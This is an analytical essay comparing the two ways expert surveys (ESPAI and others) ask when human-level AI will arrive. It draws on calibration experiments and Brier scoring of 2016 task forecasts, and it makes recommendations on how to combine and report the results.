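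The effect is small, though, as an average shortfall of 8 points in 100 is far from the factor of two in the HLMI forecasts. It also hardly shows in another measure of the same data, since the true figure was above the student's middle estimate about half the time in every group. With both forms, estimates also shifted towards 50%. When the true figure was below 50%, it was below the student's middle estimate in about 70% of cases for those who named percentages and between 62% and 72% for those who gave odds.

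### Two comparisons with fewer complications

If a student answers a general-knowledge question about the population of Los Angeles County with a wide range, the researcher can't tell whether the student is bad at expressing uncertainty or just knows little about California. *Research on the Technology of Inference and Decision* (Edwards, John and Stillwell, 1977) summarises an experiment in which Richard John and Ward Edwards avoided this problem by showing people the distribution itself.

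John and Edwards painted 6.5-inch pickup sticks partly yellow and partly blue and showed participants 26 of them at a time. The yellow lengths were spread evenly, clustered around one length, or clustered around two. In one procedure, participants gave the lengths that the yellow part of a new stick would fall below with probabilities of 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%. In another, they gave the probability that the yellow part would be no longer than 0.65, 1.95, 3.25, 4.55 and 5.85 inches. In a third, they drew the distribution as a curve. John and Edwards then measured the largest vertical distance between each person's cumulative distribution and that of the sticks shown.

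Naming lengths was substantially worse for all three shapes. The best method was either giving probabilities or drawing, depending on the shape. Edwards and colleagues concluded that the usual practice of asking for values at fixed probabilities was probably unwise.

This measure may favour the people who gave probabilities, because it counts errors in probability. Where many sticks have nearly the same length of yellow, the cumulative curve is steep, so a small error in a named length becomes a large error in probability. Measuring errors in inches might have produced a smaller difference. The experiment still controls for how much each person knew, which the other comparisons do not.

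*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) is more recent and compares the two forms most directly. It elicited distributions in small steps by asking people to compare the uncertain quantity with a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size shows a probability. In one method the probability stayed fixed and the value changed until the person thought the two were equally likely, while in the other the value stayed fixed and the probability changed.

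Fixing the value gave more accurate and precise answers, and fewer in which the probability fell as the value rose. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. But Abbas and colleagues call the advantage "slight but consistent", which is much smaller than the gap between 33% and 5% in the 1977 experiment. Their procedure guided people to each answer through a series of comparisons, whereas ESPAI respondents type three numbers, so any bias in either form may affect the survey more.

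### Why a small memory gives ranges that are too narrow

In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) propose an explanation for the difference in width that doesn't require any bias in how people think. They suggest that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as if they were all the cases there are. To estimate the population of Burma, for example, a person might think of a few other Asian countries.

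Suppose the person recalls three countries, with populations of 10, 30 and 70 million. If asked how likely it is that Burma has more than 60 million people, the person answers 33%, because one of the three countries does. Answers like this are right on average, because the share in a random sample is on average the same as the share in the whole group.

If someone asks instead for a range that is certain to contain Burma's population, the person answers 10 to 70 million. This range is much too narrow. Rank Burma and the three remembered countries by size, and assume that Burma is a typical member of the group. It is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, and it lies outside the range if it comes first or last. The range therefore contains the true figure only half the time. With $n$ remembered cases, the chance is

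$$\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

or 60% for four cases and 75% for seven. Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with the populations of 188 countries and also found that the "certain" range caught about half the true values when it came from three cases. In their calculations, a range that should catch the truth 50% of the time caught it only 34% of the time when it came from four.

The probabilities are right on average, but individual answers can be far off. If 30% of Asian countries have more than 60 million people, someone who recalls four Asian countries at random has a 24% chance ($0.7^4$) of recalling none that large and answering 0%. The account could therefore explain some of the 0% answers to the fixed-years question even if those respondents had no strong reason to rule out HLMI.

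To test the account, Hansson and colleagues asked 20 students to produce ranges for the populations of 120 countries, with a third of the ranges each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Another 20 students saw those ranges and gave the probability that each contained the true figure. The study measured overconfidence as the average stated probability minus the share of ranges that contained the true figure. It was about 10 percentage points among the students who judged ranges and significantly higher among those who produced them (p = 0.004).

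The students who had judged ranges then produced their own for the same countries, and became more overconfident (p = 0.002). The AI surveys lack this type of evidence, in which the same people give better answers in one form than in the other.

The account predicts almost no overconfidence when people judge ranges, so it doesn't explain the remaining 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that these arose because the two groups recalled some of the same countries. If everyone recalled exactly the same cases, the two forms of question would give the same result.

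Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) had earlier compared ranges that people produced with questions about one side of a distribution, such as the probability that Burma's population exceeds 75 million. People were fairly accurate on the one-sided questions but very overconfident on the ranges. The questions differed not only in whether people judged or produced an answer but also in the number of ends, since a range has two and a one-sided question has one. The 2003 experiment removed this second difference by using the same ranges in both forms. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, repeated the comparison in two further experiments and reported that judging ranges instead of producing them almost eliminated the overconfidence.

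Another method goes further and makes people consider every possible value. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked for the probability of each. In three experiments this significantly reduced overconfidence in ranges, both wide and narrow, with coarse and fine intervals. Haran writes in a dissertation on the same method that when people produce 90% ranges directly, these typically contain the right answer only about half the time.

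### Width and date are different errors

The sampling account explains why ranges are too narrow, but it predicts no shift in the 50% date. In the ranking argument, if a person recalls three cases and names the middle one, Burma is below it in two of the four possible positions and above it in the other two. The named value is therefore as likely to be too high as too low, and it agrees on average with the probabilities the same person would give.

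The experiments do little to settle the date of HLMI in the 2023 answers. If the fixed-probabilities group gave ranges that were too narrow, correcting them would move its 10% date earlier and its 90% date later. Its median 50% date would still be 20 years away, and the fixed-years group's would still be 40.

The correction would widen the disagreement over the short term. If the fixed-probabilities group erred as much as the people in the 1974 experiment, its 10% date, 5 years away, would correspond to a 24% chance, while the typical fixed-years answer was 10% within 10 years. Over the long term, the same correction would bring the two groups closer together, because it would leave a 24% chance that HLMI takes more than 50 years.

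The fixed-probability survey question also differs from the task in the range experiments because respondents name each date separately. People who name the low and high ends of a range in separate steps are modestly less overconfident than people who give both at once. The fixed-probability question may therefore produce less overconfidence than the range experiments suggest.

Answers to fixed-values questions can also be overconfident. In one test, two weather forecasters predicted the median of the next day's high temperature and then gave the probability that the true figure would lie within a fixed distance of it. Their probabilities were too high across the whole range they used, even though they made such forecasts for a living.

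### Quantities that may have no value

Every quantity in these experiments had a true value, but a forecast of HLMI may not have one. This difference could affect the 50% date as well as the width. Under the sampling account, the 50% date can shift if some of the remembered cases never happened, although nobody appears to have tested this version of the account.

Suppose a researcher recalls five technologies that people once predicted. Three arrived, after 10, 20 and 40 years, and two never did. If a survey asks for the chance that a new technology will arrive within 20 years, the researcher should answer 40%, because two of the five did. If it asks how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%, the researcher should answer 40, because it took that long for at least half of the five to arrive. But the two failures have no arrival date, so the researcher may leave them out, take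 the median of 10, 20 and 40, and answer 20.

This gives a gap of the right size and direction, and it makes the fixed-years question more accurate. However, the numbers were chosen to illustrate the idea, and others would give a smaller gap or none. The idea is also open to the same objection as the explanation that respondents take arrival for granted, because the gap also appears for tasks that both groups thought almost certain. That objection would be weaker if people also leave out technologies that are merely late, since those have no arrival date yet either.

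An experiment could check this by asking about events that may not occur, such as the year a company will first make a profit, and including some companies that went bankrupt without making one. Researchers could then score both forms against what happened. The fixed-values form would also be easier to score, because "not by that date" is a valid outcome for every question. If a company never makes a profit, there is no year to compare with a person's 50% date, and researchers can only record that the date was too early.

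### One event and many respondents

Measuring calibration also requires many events. Fujii and colleagues note that the measure applies to collections of distributions, not to a single one. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2043 and it arrives in 2040, that does not show that 30% was the wrong probability. Having 1,714 respondents doesn't help, because they all forecast the same event. The 1977 experiment had far fewer people, but it had 18 true answers to compare with theirs.

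The results on width more plausibly carry over to forecasting in general. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* cites several studies in which people gave ranges that were too narrow, both when forecasting real quantities and when answering general-knowledge questions. Expertise may help, and Hansson and colleagues suggest that experts are often better calibrated because they have more cases to recall. But AI researchers have no cases of HLMI to recall, so they would have to draw on other technologies or narrower advances in AI.

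Feedback seems to help too. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people's forecasts of ranges were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning how noisy the data were, rather than from simply giving very wide ranges. People forecasting HLMI get no such feedback until it arrives.

The experiments also don't provide a number for correcting a survey's dates. In a comment included in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron doubts that any mathematical method of fixing overconfident ranges would work consistently, but thinks that some psychological manipulations might help a lot. He adds that he doesn't know the literature very well. The experiments fit his view, since the size of the bias changed with the quantity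 being estimated, the shape of the distribution and whether people answered in odds or in probabilities. Someone who doubled every fixed-probability date would be relying on the gap between the two forms of question in the AI surveys, with no support from these experiments.

The evidence therefore gives a modest reason to prefer the fixed-years question. That question gives better ranges in most of the comparisons, and it shifted people's answers less in the one experiment that checked for underestimation. But that experiment had 66 students. It also used percentages, which can't exceed 100, while years have no upper limit, so it is too weak a basis for choosing 2057 over 2040.

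The method that Haran, Moore and Morewedge used suggests a third form of the survey question. Respondents would divide 100% among "within 10 years", "10 to 20 years", "20 to 40 years", "later than that" and "never". They would therefore have to give a probability for "never", which neither ESPAI form asks for directly. The years in the options could still influence the answers. Haran and colleagues found that the width of the range and the size of the intervals made little difference, but their experiments used quantities with known true values.

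## Which form has come closer on AI milestones that can now be checked?

The AI surveys can't yet show which form is more accurate, but some forecasts from the 2016 edition can now be checked. The fixed-years group estimated how likely it was that each of 32 tasks would be feasible for AI within 10 years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities group did better on the tasks that AI mastered early. Over all 32 tasks, which group did better depends on how one judges a few close cases.

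### What the two groups forecast for 2026

AI Impacts published the median answers to both forms for all 32 tasks. For 24 of them, the fixed-probabilities median for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance was exactly 10 years, so it can be compared directly with the fixed-years median for 10 years. The fixed-years median probability was lower for 15 of the 24, the same for 5 and higher for 4. It was also lower for six of the other eight tasks.

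Adding up the medians gives a rough idea of how many tasks each group expected AI to be able to do by mid-2026. The total is about 13 of the 32 for the fixed-years group and about 18 for the fixed-probabilities group. (Where year 10 fell between two of the fixed-probabilities dates, this calculation joins them with a straight line. It counts anything above 90% as 90%.)

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

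$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The fixed-years group gave AI a 40% chance of being able to do phone banking within 10 years, and the fixed-probabilities group gave it 90%. If AI could do it by mid-2026, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.36 and 0.01. If it couldn't, they are 0.16 and 0.81.

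If an event has a true chance $r$, a forecast of $p$ gets an average Brier score of $r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2$, which is lowest (best) when $p = r$. Forecasters therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

### A first scoring in 2023

Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks AI could do by February 2023 and scored the median forecasts. He counted 10 tasks, compared with about 9 implied by the experts' answers. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.21. Another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19.

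He scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the fixed-years question was still more than three years away. He also checked how the experts would have scored if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, which is close to what the fixed-years question produces for a typical task. The score worsened to about 0.27, and it worsened further, to 0.29, when the dates were two-thirds as far away.

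This is mild evidence for the fixed-probabilities dates, and the method is coarse. Levermore gave each task the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed and did not interpolate between them. Four tasks had a 50% date exactly 5 years away, and he scored them at 5.5 years. If those dates were a fifth later, at 6 years, the forecasts would drop from 50% to 10%. He also warns that accuracy on near-term tasks may be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones.

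### Scoring both forms at ten years

The ten tasks on Levermore's list were feasible in 2023 and so were still feasible in 2026, which means forecasts for 2026 can be checked too. The fixed-probabilities medians for year 10 were closer on six of the tasks, including answering easy factual questions and winning at poker, and the two forms tied on three. The fixed-years median was closer only for transcribing accented speech. The average scores are about 0.15 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed years.

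Including the other 22 tasks can reverse that result. The table gives the average score over all 32 tasks under each of three assumptions about what AI could do by mid-2026. Neither AI Impacts nor Levermore reports these scores, which are calculated from the published medians.

| Tasks assumed feasible by mid-2026 | Fixed-years medians | Fixed-probabilities medians |
|---|---|---|
| Only Levermore's 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
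| Those 10 and five more | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| All 32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The five extra tasks in the middle row are writing a high-school history essay, ordinary translation, phone banking, recognising an object from a single labelled picture, and translating speech in a new language from subtitled films. When these are counted as feasible, bringing the total to 15, the two forms are almost equally accurate. Counting another task as feasible usually favours the fixed-probabilities group, because that group usually gave the higher probability.

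AI has probably now achieved more than 15 of the 2016 tasks. Levermore's 90% interval for early 2023 ran from 7 to 15, and language models have improved a great deal since then. If the number is above 15, the fixed-probabilities form is ahead on those tasks. But this count is a guess, and which tasks were achieved matters as much as how many. For example, the Go task was to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played, and the two groups gave it probabilities of roughly 55% and 10%. Whether it counts as achieved affects the comparison about three times as much as whether the translation task does.

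The wording makes some judgements even harder. A task counts as feasible once a lab could do it within a year, so a first demonstration in early 2027 may mean that the task was feasible in mid-2026. Levermore allowed an extra year for this, and the same allowance would keep the 10-year outcomes open until mid-2027.

The two forms have so far been almost equally accurate on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016 the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 1% chance within 10 years, while the fixed-probabilities group said the chance would reach 10% in 15 years. HLMI did not exist by mid-2026, so the fixed-years forecast was closer, by less than 0.01 on the Brier score.

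A proper comparison would start from the individual answers, because with about 22 people per form on each task, a few of them can shift the median a lot, and the median answer's score is not the same as a typical respondent's score. It would also need to include the tasks that AI still can't do and have judges decide the 32 outcomes without seeing the forecasts.

### Why early arrivals favour the earlier dates

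Scoring only the milestones AI has reached would favor the fixed-probabilities group. Once a milestone has arrived, the higher of two probabilities always gets the better score, even if the lower one was the more sensible forecast at the time, and the fixed-probabilities group usually gave the higher one. On Levermore's ten successes among the 2016 tasks, the fixed-probabilities medians score 0.15 and the fixed-years medians 0.26, where lower is better. If those ten were the only successes by 2026, the fixed-probabilities medians would do worse over the full list, scoring 0.29 against 0.20.

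The same problem affects dates. When a milestone arrives, any later date is immediately shown to be too late, but a date can be shown to be too early only after it has passed without the milestone arriving. So in the first years after a survey, most of the visible errors are dates that were too late.

The 2023 answers on HLMI show how long the wait can be. The median fixed-years answers were 10%, 30% and 50% within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the fixed-probabilities medians imply about 23%, 50% and 77% for the same dates. If HLMI arrives within 10 years, the 10-year answers score 0.81 on fixed years and 0.59 on fixed probabilities. If it hasn't arrived within 20 years, the 20-year answers score 0.09 and 0.25, and the fixed-years group is closer. Averaging over all three dates gives:

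| When HLMI arrives | Fixed-years medians | Fixed-probabilities medians |
|---|---|---|
| By 2033 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 2034 to 2043 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2044 to 2063 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After 2063, or never | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The fixed-probabilities group could prove to be closer within a few years. The fixed-years group would be ahead in 2043 if HLMI still didn't exist, but it would lose that lead if HLMI arrived by 2063.

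Whichever group wins, one milestone is very little evidence. Suppose one form gives 30%, the other gives 50%, and 50% is the true chance. The better forecast then beats the other by 0.04 per milestone on average, but the difference on any single milestone varies with a standard deviation of 0.20. For the average lead over $n$ milestones to be two standard errors above zero,

$$0.04 = 2 \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 100.$$

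The 32 tasks from the 2016 survey are not independent, because many of them depend on the same advances in large neural networks. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Tasks therefore tend to succeed or fail in groups, and the more accurate form may differ between groups. A list weighted towards writing would favour the fixed-probabilities answers, while one weighted towards physical tasks such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO would favour the fixed-years answers.

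The first fixed-years answers from the later surveys can be checked in 2029 for Zhang and colleagues' survey, 2032 for ESPAI 2022 and 2033 for ESPAI 2023. ESPAI 2023 should give the best test, because it has far more answers per task. But 32 of its 39 tasks come from the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues kept them whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Tasks that were already feasible in 2023 can't be used to test whether forecasts made that year gave dates that were too early.

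### A Millennium Prize problem

The most striking early arrival so far is in mathematics. In 2023 respondents were asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date of 2050, the latest for any of the 39 tasks.

Less than three years later, OpenAI published what it called a solution to one of the seven problems (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's internal system produced a proof that such a flow can break down. The company released the proof in writing and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

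The proof has held up so far, with complications. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* on 11 September 2026 that the problem had "apparently been settled". According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

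The construction also uses an outside force on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a breakdown with no outside force, but they had not yet released the numerical data that others need to check it.

In late November *Millennium Prize Problems*, on the online reference site MathWorld, still listed Navier–Stokes as having a "proposed solution". On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, so it could not award the prize before late 2028.

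The survey asked about feasibility, so we can judge the forecast before the institute awards a prize. A second result strengthens the case. Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. MathWorld lists that problem as solved. It is less clear whether this counts as AI solving the problem, because Alpöge chose the approach and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Navier–Stokes result fits the survey's task better because OpenAI credits the proof to its own system, though outsiders have confirmed less of it.

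If either result counts, the 2050 date was far too late. That is little evidence about which form is more accurate, because the 27-year estimate pools the answers to both. If the forms differed by a factor of two, as they did for HLMI, and 27 years were the geometric mean, the fixed-probabilities date would be about 19 years away and the fixed-years date about 38. The fixed-probabilities date would be closer, but both would have missed by more than 15 years, so a miss this large is better evidence about AI progress in mathematics than about question wording.

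This example was also chosen because it came early. The same 2023 respondents estimated that it would take 17 years for AI to have a 50% chance of installing the electrical wiring in a new home. Nobody can show before 2040 that this date was too early.

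## How should the two sets of answers be combined and reported?

Survey authors who need a single date can reasonably give the two forms equal weight, as long as they also publish the date from each. Neither the experiments on judgement nor the forecasts that have come due give a strong reason to discard either form. The exact weights also matter fairly little, since counting one form twice as heavily as the other would move the 2023 date for HLMI by only about three years.

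### What 2047 means

In the 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues say they weight the two forms equally because they "do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other". In the corresponding section of the journal version, they say only that all displayed results combine both forms. Equal weighting takes no extra step, because about half of the respondents answered each form.

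The pooled curve reaches 50% in 2047. A straight line between the average fixed-years answers puts that group at about 39% in that year, so the fixed-probabilities group must have been at about 61%. Since AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, 2047 is a compromise between two ways of asking the question rather than between researchers with different views.

### Three ways to handle the gap

The argument for equal weights is easiest to see with probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that one of the two forms gives the right probability, and puts the chance that it is the fixed-years form at $q$. Their best forecast is then

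$$p = q\,p_{\text{years}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{probabilities}}.$$

The median answers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 30% on the fixed-years questions and 50% on the fixed-probabilities questions. Someone with no idea which is right sets $q$ to a half and gets 40%. Someone who takes the judgement experiments as modest support for the fixed-years form might set $q$ to two-thirds and get 37%.

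The combined date also depends on the weight given to the fixed-years answers. The three published dates for 2023 (17, 24 and 34 years away) fit the formula $17 \times 2^q$ when that weight, $q$, is zero, a half and one. If the formula also holds for weights in between, a weight of two-thirds gives 27 years, or 2050, and a weight of one-third gives 21 years, or 2044.

Averaging also limits the error from choosing the wrong form. If HLMI arrives within 20 years, forecasts of 30% and 50% get Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.25, and the 40% average gets 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16. In both cases the 40% forecast scores slightly better than the expected result of picking a form by coin toss, but worse than the better form.

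Averaging the two answers assumes that the truth is at one of them or between them. If both forms give dates that are far too late, as may have happened with the Millennium Prize problems, every weighted average will be too late as well. The result of equal weighting also depends on how many forms the survey uses. If AI Impacts added a third form that asked people to divide 100% among several periods, each form would get a third of the weight, and the headline date could move without any researcher changing their mind.

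Using only the fixed-years form would avoid asking respondents to date an event that may never happen, and would make every forecast easy to score. But it works badly for distant milestones such as FAOL, where the analyst has to supply the 50% date. It also did worse than the fixed-probability form on the 2016 tasks that AI mastered early.

Using only the fixed-probabilities form gives a 50% date from each respondent, however far away, and results that are comparable with most earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues used only these respondents to test whether the 2023 date for HLMI was really earlier than the 2022 date (p = 0.0001). One form is enough for that test, because a bias that stays constant between editions doesn't create a trend. But the wording assumes that HLMI will arrive and probably produces ranges that are too narrow, so this form alone is not enough to judge whether 2040 is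 a good forecast.

Publishing both dates leaves the choice to readers, who may pick the one they like. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski found something similar with HLMI and FAOL, which the ESPAI team reports separately. Of the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He concludes that a single headline figure is necessary, with the separate results also available.

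He takes the same position on the two question forms. He points out that anyone who objects to combining HLMI with FAOL should, for consistency, also object to combining fixed-year with fixed-probability answers, which the ESPAI team has always done. He adds that a purist might call expert opinion on the date "undefined or unstable", since it changes so much with the wording.

I think the objection to publishing both answers is weaker for the two question forms than for HLMI and FAOL. A range covering the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL would be too wide to be useful, but "between 2040 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked" is short enough for a newspaper.

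### Comparing surveys that used different forms

Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, used only the fixed-probability form. They asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. Respondents picked a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". The median year given for 50% was 2040.

Comparing the 2013 forecast of 2040 with the pooled ESPAI dates suggests that researchers pushed their forecasts for HLMI back by 21 years between 2013 and 2016, to 2061, and that even in 2023 they expected it seven years later than people had in 2013. With only the fixed-probabilities answers, the differences shrink to 16 years and three years.

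The table compares surveys on that form only. It includes a survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, which Müller and Bostrom describe, and one that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran at three AI conferences in 2018 and reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

| Survey | Milestone | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 (35 people) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
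| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | about 2056 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI systems together can do 99% of the tasks people are paid for | 2068 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2043 |

The dates still vary a lot, and the question form can no longer be the reason. Definitions and samples differ a great deal between surveys. For instance, 72 of the 170 respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose attendees tend to expect it sooner. Only the two ESPAI rows use the same definition and similar samples, and they show a clear move towards earlier dates.

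Surveys that ask the same form of question can still treat "never" differently. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Only 4% of respondents ticked "never" for the 50% date, so the published median of 2040 is hardly affected. But 16.5% ticked it for the 90% date, and the published median of 2075 is based only on the people who named a year. Ranking the "never" answers last would move that median later, to the year by which 60% of those people's 90% dates fall.

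The 2023 ESPAI respondents had no "never" box, and hardly any typed "never" about HLMI. The contrast suggests that a visible option matters, though the samples differed. People can also express this view without a box. In the 2018 survey, 15 of 164 people gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues read these as "never" and left them out of the analysis.

Some of the oldest surveys used neither fixed-year nor fixed-probability questions. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants chose the period in which they expected machines to become able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". These figures are shares of participants, not probabilities. Participants could all choose "never" even if each of them gave the milestone a 40% chance of ever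 happening, so no reanalysis can turn these votes into a date comparable with 2047.

Comparing ESPAI editions with one another is much safer, because each one pools the same two question forms. Even then, the fixed-years question refers to different calendar years in each edition. "Within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey. Analysts can compare the raw answers for the same number of years ahead, but to measure how the forecast for a particular year changed, they have to fit curves.

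### Asking whether before asking when

The fixed-probabilities form combines two questions that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel separately in April and May 2026: whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

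The median expert's 80% chance and conditional year of 2050 came with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again if it happens at all. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the year when experts think AGI is as likely as not. The 2057–58 estimate combines medians from two questions, so it may not match any real panellist's forecast.

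This design addresses only one of the suspected causes of the framing gap. The second step still asks people to name a date, so any tendency to name dates that are too early would remain. The 2100 limit also makes the conditional date earlier. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, spread equally over the years from 2026, has an overall 50% date of 2100 but a conditional date of 2063, so readers need both numbers to interpret either one.

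Asking what the panel will agree on makes the forecast possible to check, but adds another layer of interpretation. This caused a problem with an earlier question from the institute, which asked what share of panellists would say that the world in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert expected 23%. According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then rewrote the result in the wording of the question after criticism. The two readings are very different, because a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario is also certain that most of the panel won't.

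### Letting respondents see the conflict

Another design would give each person both forms and ask them to settle any disagreement. A researcher who gave a 30% chance within 20 years on one screen, and then 20 years as the date for a 50% chance on the next, would see the two answers side by side and choose between them. Survey teams would need to randomise the order of the forms and record the answers before any revision, so that each person's answers to the first form could continue the existing series. The revised answers would be coherent, and the direction of the revisions would show which form people trust more on reflection. The form they trust more may not be the more accurate one, though, and some people would just change whichever number is easier to change.

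The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues comes closest to trying this, though not deliberately. It asked the same people what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do now, in five years and in ten, and then how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do half of them. The median shares were 21.5%, 40% and 60%, and a straight line between the last two reaches half of all tasks after 7.5 years. The median answer to the second question was 10 years. The question that named the years therefore produced the earlier forecast, the reverse of the usual gap. But it asked for a quantity instead of a probability, and people who had just estimated the shares may have used them to answer the second question.

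An easier option is to show respondents the curve that their three answers imply, so they can correct a bad fit. An online form could also flag probabilities that fall over time, which the ESPAI team has had to discard. Müller and Bostrom did something similar on a different question, showing a running total that was green when the probabilities added up to 100% and red otherwise.

However, respondents might accept whatever shape the software draws, especially for dates they haven't thought about. The designers would have to let the curve level off below 100%, so that respondents can give some probability to "never", and should test whether a different starting curve changes the answers.

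### What to put in the headline

Better questions won't help much if the headline is still a single median year. Adamczewski advises reporting two points on the probability curve. For the 2023 survey, he suggests saying that experts think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. Where there is room, he would also report how much respondents disagree. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

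Reporting two points is clearly better than reporting one, because it stops readers from treating the 50% date as a prediction. But his figures pool four groups of answers (HLMI and FAOL, each in both forms), so the range doesn't show the framing gap separately. He acknowledges that part of the spread comes from the wording rather than from disagreement among experts. For HLMI alone, the published method gives 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. Because 2110 is 47 years after the last date shown to the fixed-years group, that estimate depends heavily on the fitted curves.

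In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers go further and advise governments to treat forecasts as tools for building scenarios, not as point estimates. They note that framing effects within one definition can move a date by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap for HLMI in 2023. Their main illustration, though, is the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. They wrongly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the question is about feasibility, and incorrectly attach Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI to the ESPAI dates. Planners who rely on the review could mistakenly conclude that respondents forecast a 69-year delay between a capability and its use in the economy.

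A headline based on the raw answers needs no fitted curves or choice of weights. In 2023, the typical researcher gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2043 when asked for the probability by that year, but answered 2043 when asked for the date by which the chance would reach 50%. For FAOL, such a headline could include only the dates for a 10% chance.
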